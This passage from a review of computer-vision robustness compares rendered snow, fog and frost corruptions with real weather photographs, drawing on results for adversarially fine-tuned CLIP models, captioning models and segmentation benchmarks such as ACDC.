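| FARE | 4/255 | 42.6 | 24.1 |
| LORE | 4/255 | 50.1 | 32.6 |

On ImageNet-C, the FARE model trained at 2/255 lost substantial accuracy, while the LORE model lost much less. LORE beat the original CLIP on some corruptions, such as JPEG compression. Preserving clean features therefore seems to protect corruption robustness too, though a gain on JPEG compression is not evidence of a gain on snow.

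The clearest result for weather comes from image captioning rather than classification. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports tests of a language model that took its image features from CLIP or from one of two adversarially fine-tuned versions, FARE and Sim-CLIP, both trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. The fine-tuned versions' caption scores fell by more than half on corruptions including snow, frost and fog, and the original CLIP did best on every type of corruption. On clean images, FARE scored only 7% below CLIP, so lower general quality can't explain the drop.

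Fine-tuning against a weaker attack might do less harm. Kireev and colleagues got their gains in snow with attacks well below the usual strength, and FARE at 1/255 lowers CLIP's clean accuracy by only three points. Captioning results at 4/255 can't show whether such mild fine-tuning would help in snow.

Fine-tuned CLIP can also do worse than the original on unaltered photographs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an adversarially robust CLIP got 34.2% right on ImageNet-A, lower than the original CLIP. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified. SigLIP 2 was the most robust model in nearly all of the paper's tests.

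Fine-tuning on the corruption works better, at least when the test uses the same corruption. *VisMoDAl* (2025) describes fine-tuning BLIP-2, a captioning model, on pictures with rendered snow at severity 4. The model's captions for new pictures with the same snow improved on every measure. Even 132 training pictures helped, and 132 carefully selected pictures worked nearly as well as the full training set.

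Such gains may not carry over to other kinds of corruption. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 on either blurred or noisy pictures, using 10,000 photographs each time. The blur and noise were generated without using the classifier, so they weren't adversarial, despite the title. Training on one corruption barely changed accuracy on the other, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. The experiment didn't include snow, but it gives little reason to expect that training on noise or blur would prepare a large model for it.

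### From rendered snow to photographs

Rendering snow takes less work than photographing it, but its value as a test depends on whether it predicts results on real pictures. Taori and colleagues tested how well effective robustness to each synthetic corruption predicts effective robustness on unaltered photographs and video frames. The table gives the correlations across models with special training or extra data, using the saved ImageNet-C files.

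| Rendered corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Worst nearby video frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Frost | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

(ImageNetV2 is a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set. ObjectNet shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The video columns are for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and "worst nearby frame" counts a model as right only if it also labels the neighbouring frames correctly.)

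A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation between models, so robustness to rendered snow only weakly predicts robustness to a new set of photographs. It better predicts stability between video frames. The negative correlation for fog is probably due to adversarial training, which makes predicted labels steadier from frame to frame but greatly reduces accuracy in fog.

The low correlations show that snow robustness isn't a general kind of robustness. However, none of these test sets is about weather, so the correlations don't establish whether accuracy on rendered snow predicts accuracy in real snow. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) shows that some selections of synthetic corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

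In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic corruptions directly with real weather in driving scenes. The task was semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in ordinary conditions. The researchers tested each model on Cityscapes images with severity-3 corruptions and on ACDC, which has photographs of similar streets in real snow, fog, rain and darkness.

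| Rendered corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Rendered snow did best, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to people. Rendered frost was a better guide to real fog than rendered fog was. One reason may be that the ImageNet-C code ignores distance, whereas real fog hides a far-off car more than a near one. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) similarly contrasts the simplified weather in such benchmarks with physical simulations that account for distance and visibility.

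Agnihotri and colleagues go too far, even for snow, when they conclude that the high average correlation makes it unnecessary to collect real pictures in bad weather. Correlation reflects how models compare with each other and doesn't measure how close their rendered scores are to their real ones. If three models scored 60, 50 and 40 in rendered snow and 30, 25 and 20 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect even though the rendered scores were double the real ones. The study also used raw scores instead of effective robustness, so some of the correlation may exist because better models do better everywhere. This can't be the whole explanation, or fog would probably have shown a stronger correlation too.

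### Falling snow and snow on the ground

Falling snow hides parts of an object and lowers its contrast. Snow on the ground can leave the object in full view but cover the grass, road or pavement around it. A classifier that relies partly on green pasture to recognise sheep could fail on a sheep in a white field under a clear sky. A snowy background can also help a classifier recognise objects that are usually photographed in snow. Snowploughs and snowmobiles are both ImageNet classes, and most training photographs of them presumably contain snow.

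ImageNet-C's snow corruption adds flakes and whitens the image, but it doesn't cover the ground. ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds, is perhaps the natural test set closest to the problem of covered ground, although it isn't about winter. Its correlation with rendered snow is only 0.14, and 0.02 when Taori and colleagues rendered the snow afresh instead of using the saved files. A good snow score is therefore little evidence that a classifier can recognize objects without their usual backgrounds.

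Pretraining helps more with ObjectNet than one might expect from the snow results. Liu and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised ViT-L's accuracy on ObjectNet from 11.2% to 30.5%, while adversarial training lowered Swin-B's from 25.5% to 15.5%. If backgrounds are the main difficulty in a snowy landscape, a pretrained model is probably a better choice than an adversarially trained one.

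The ACDC result doesn't separate the two kinds of snow, because the data set groups photographs by weather and a snowy street can have both. The whitening in ImageNet-C makes a scene paler, much as snow cover does, and this might explain part of the high correlation, but Agnihotri and colleagues didn't test it.

Many photographs of real snow were collected for programs that remove snow from pictures. *DesnowNet* (2017) introduced Snow100K, which has 1,329 real snowy photographs from Flickr alongside 100,000 artificial ones. *Snow Mask Guided Adaptive Residual Network for Image Snow Removal* (2022) criticises the Flickr photographs for watermarks and artistic editing, and offers 24 unprocessed photographs instead. A single mistake on a set of 24 changes accuracy by four points. The 1,329 Flickr photographs would be enough for a useful test, with a margin of error under three points. But a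 low score on them could still come from unusual objects or poor photography rather than snow, because there are no matching pictures of the same scenes without snow.

Another approach is to make rendered snow resemble photographs more closely. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, measures two visual properties that distinguish real snowy pictures from clear ones, and requires every severity of rendered snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This rules out snow far heavier or lighter than any in the photographs, but *CrowdCC* notes that it doesn't establish whether models would rank in the same order in real weather. Testing this for classifiers would require photographs of the same objects in clear weather, in falling snow, and on snow-covered ground after the snowfall has stopped.
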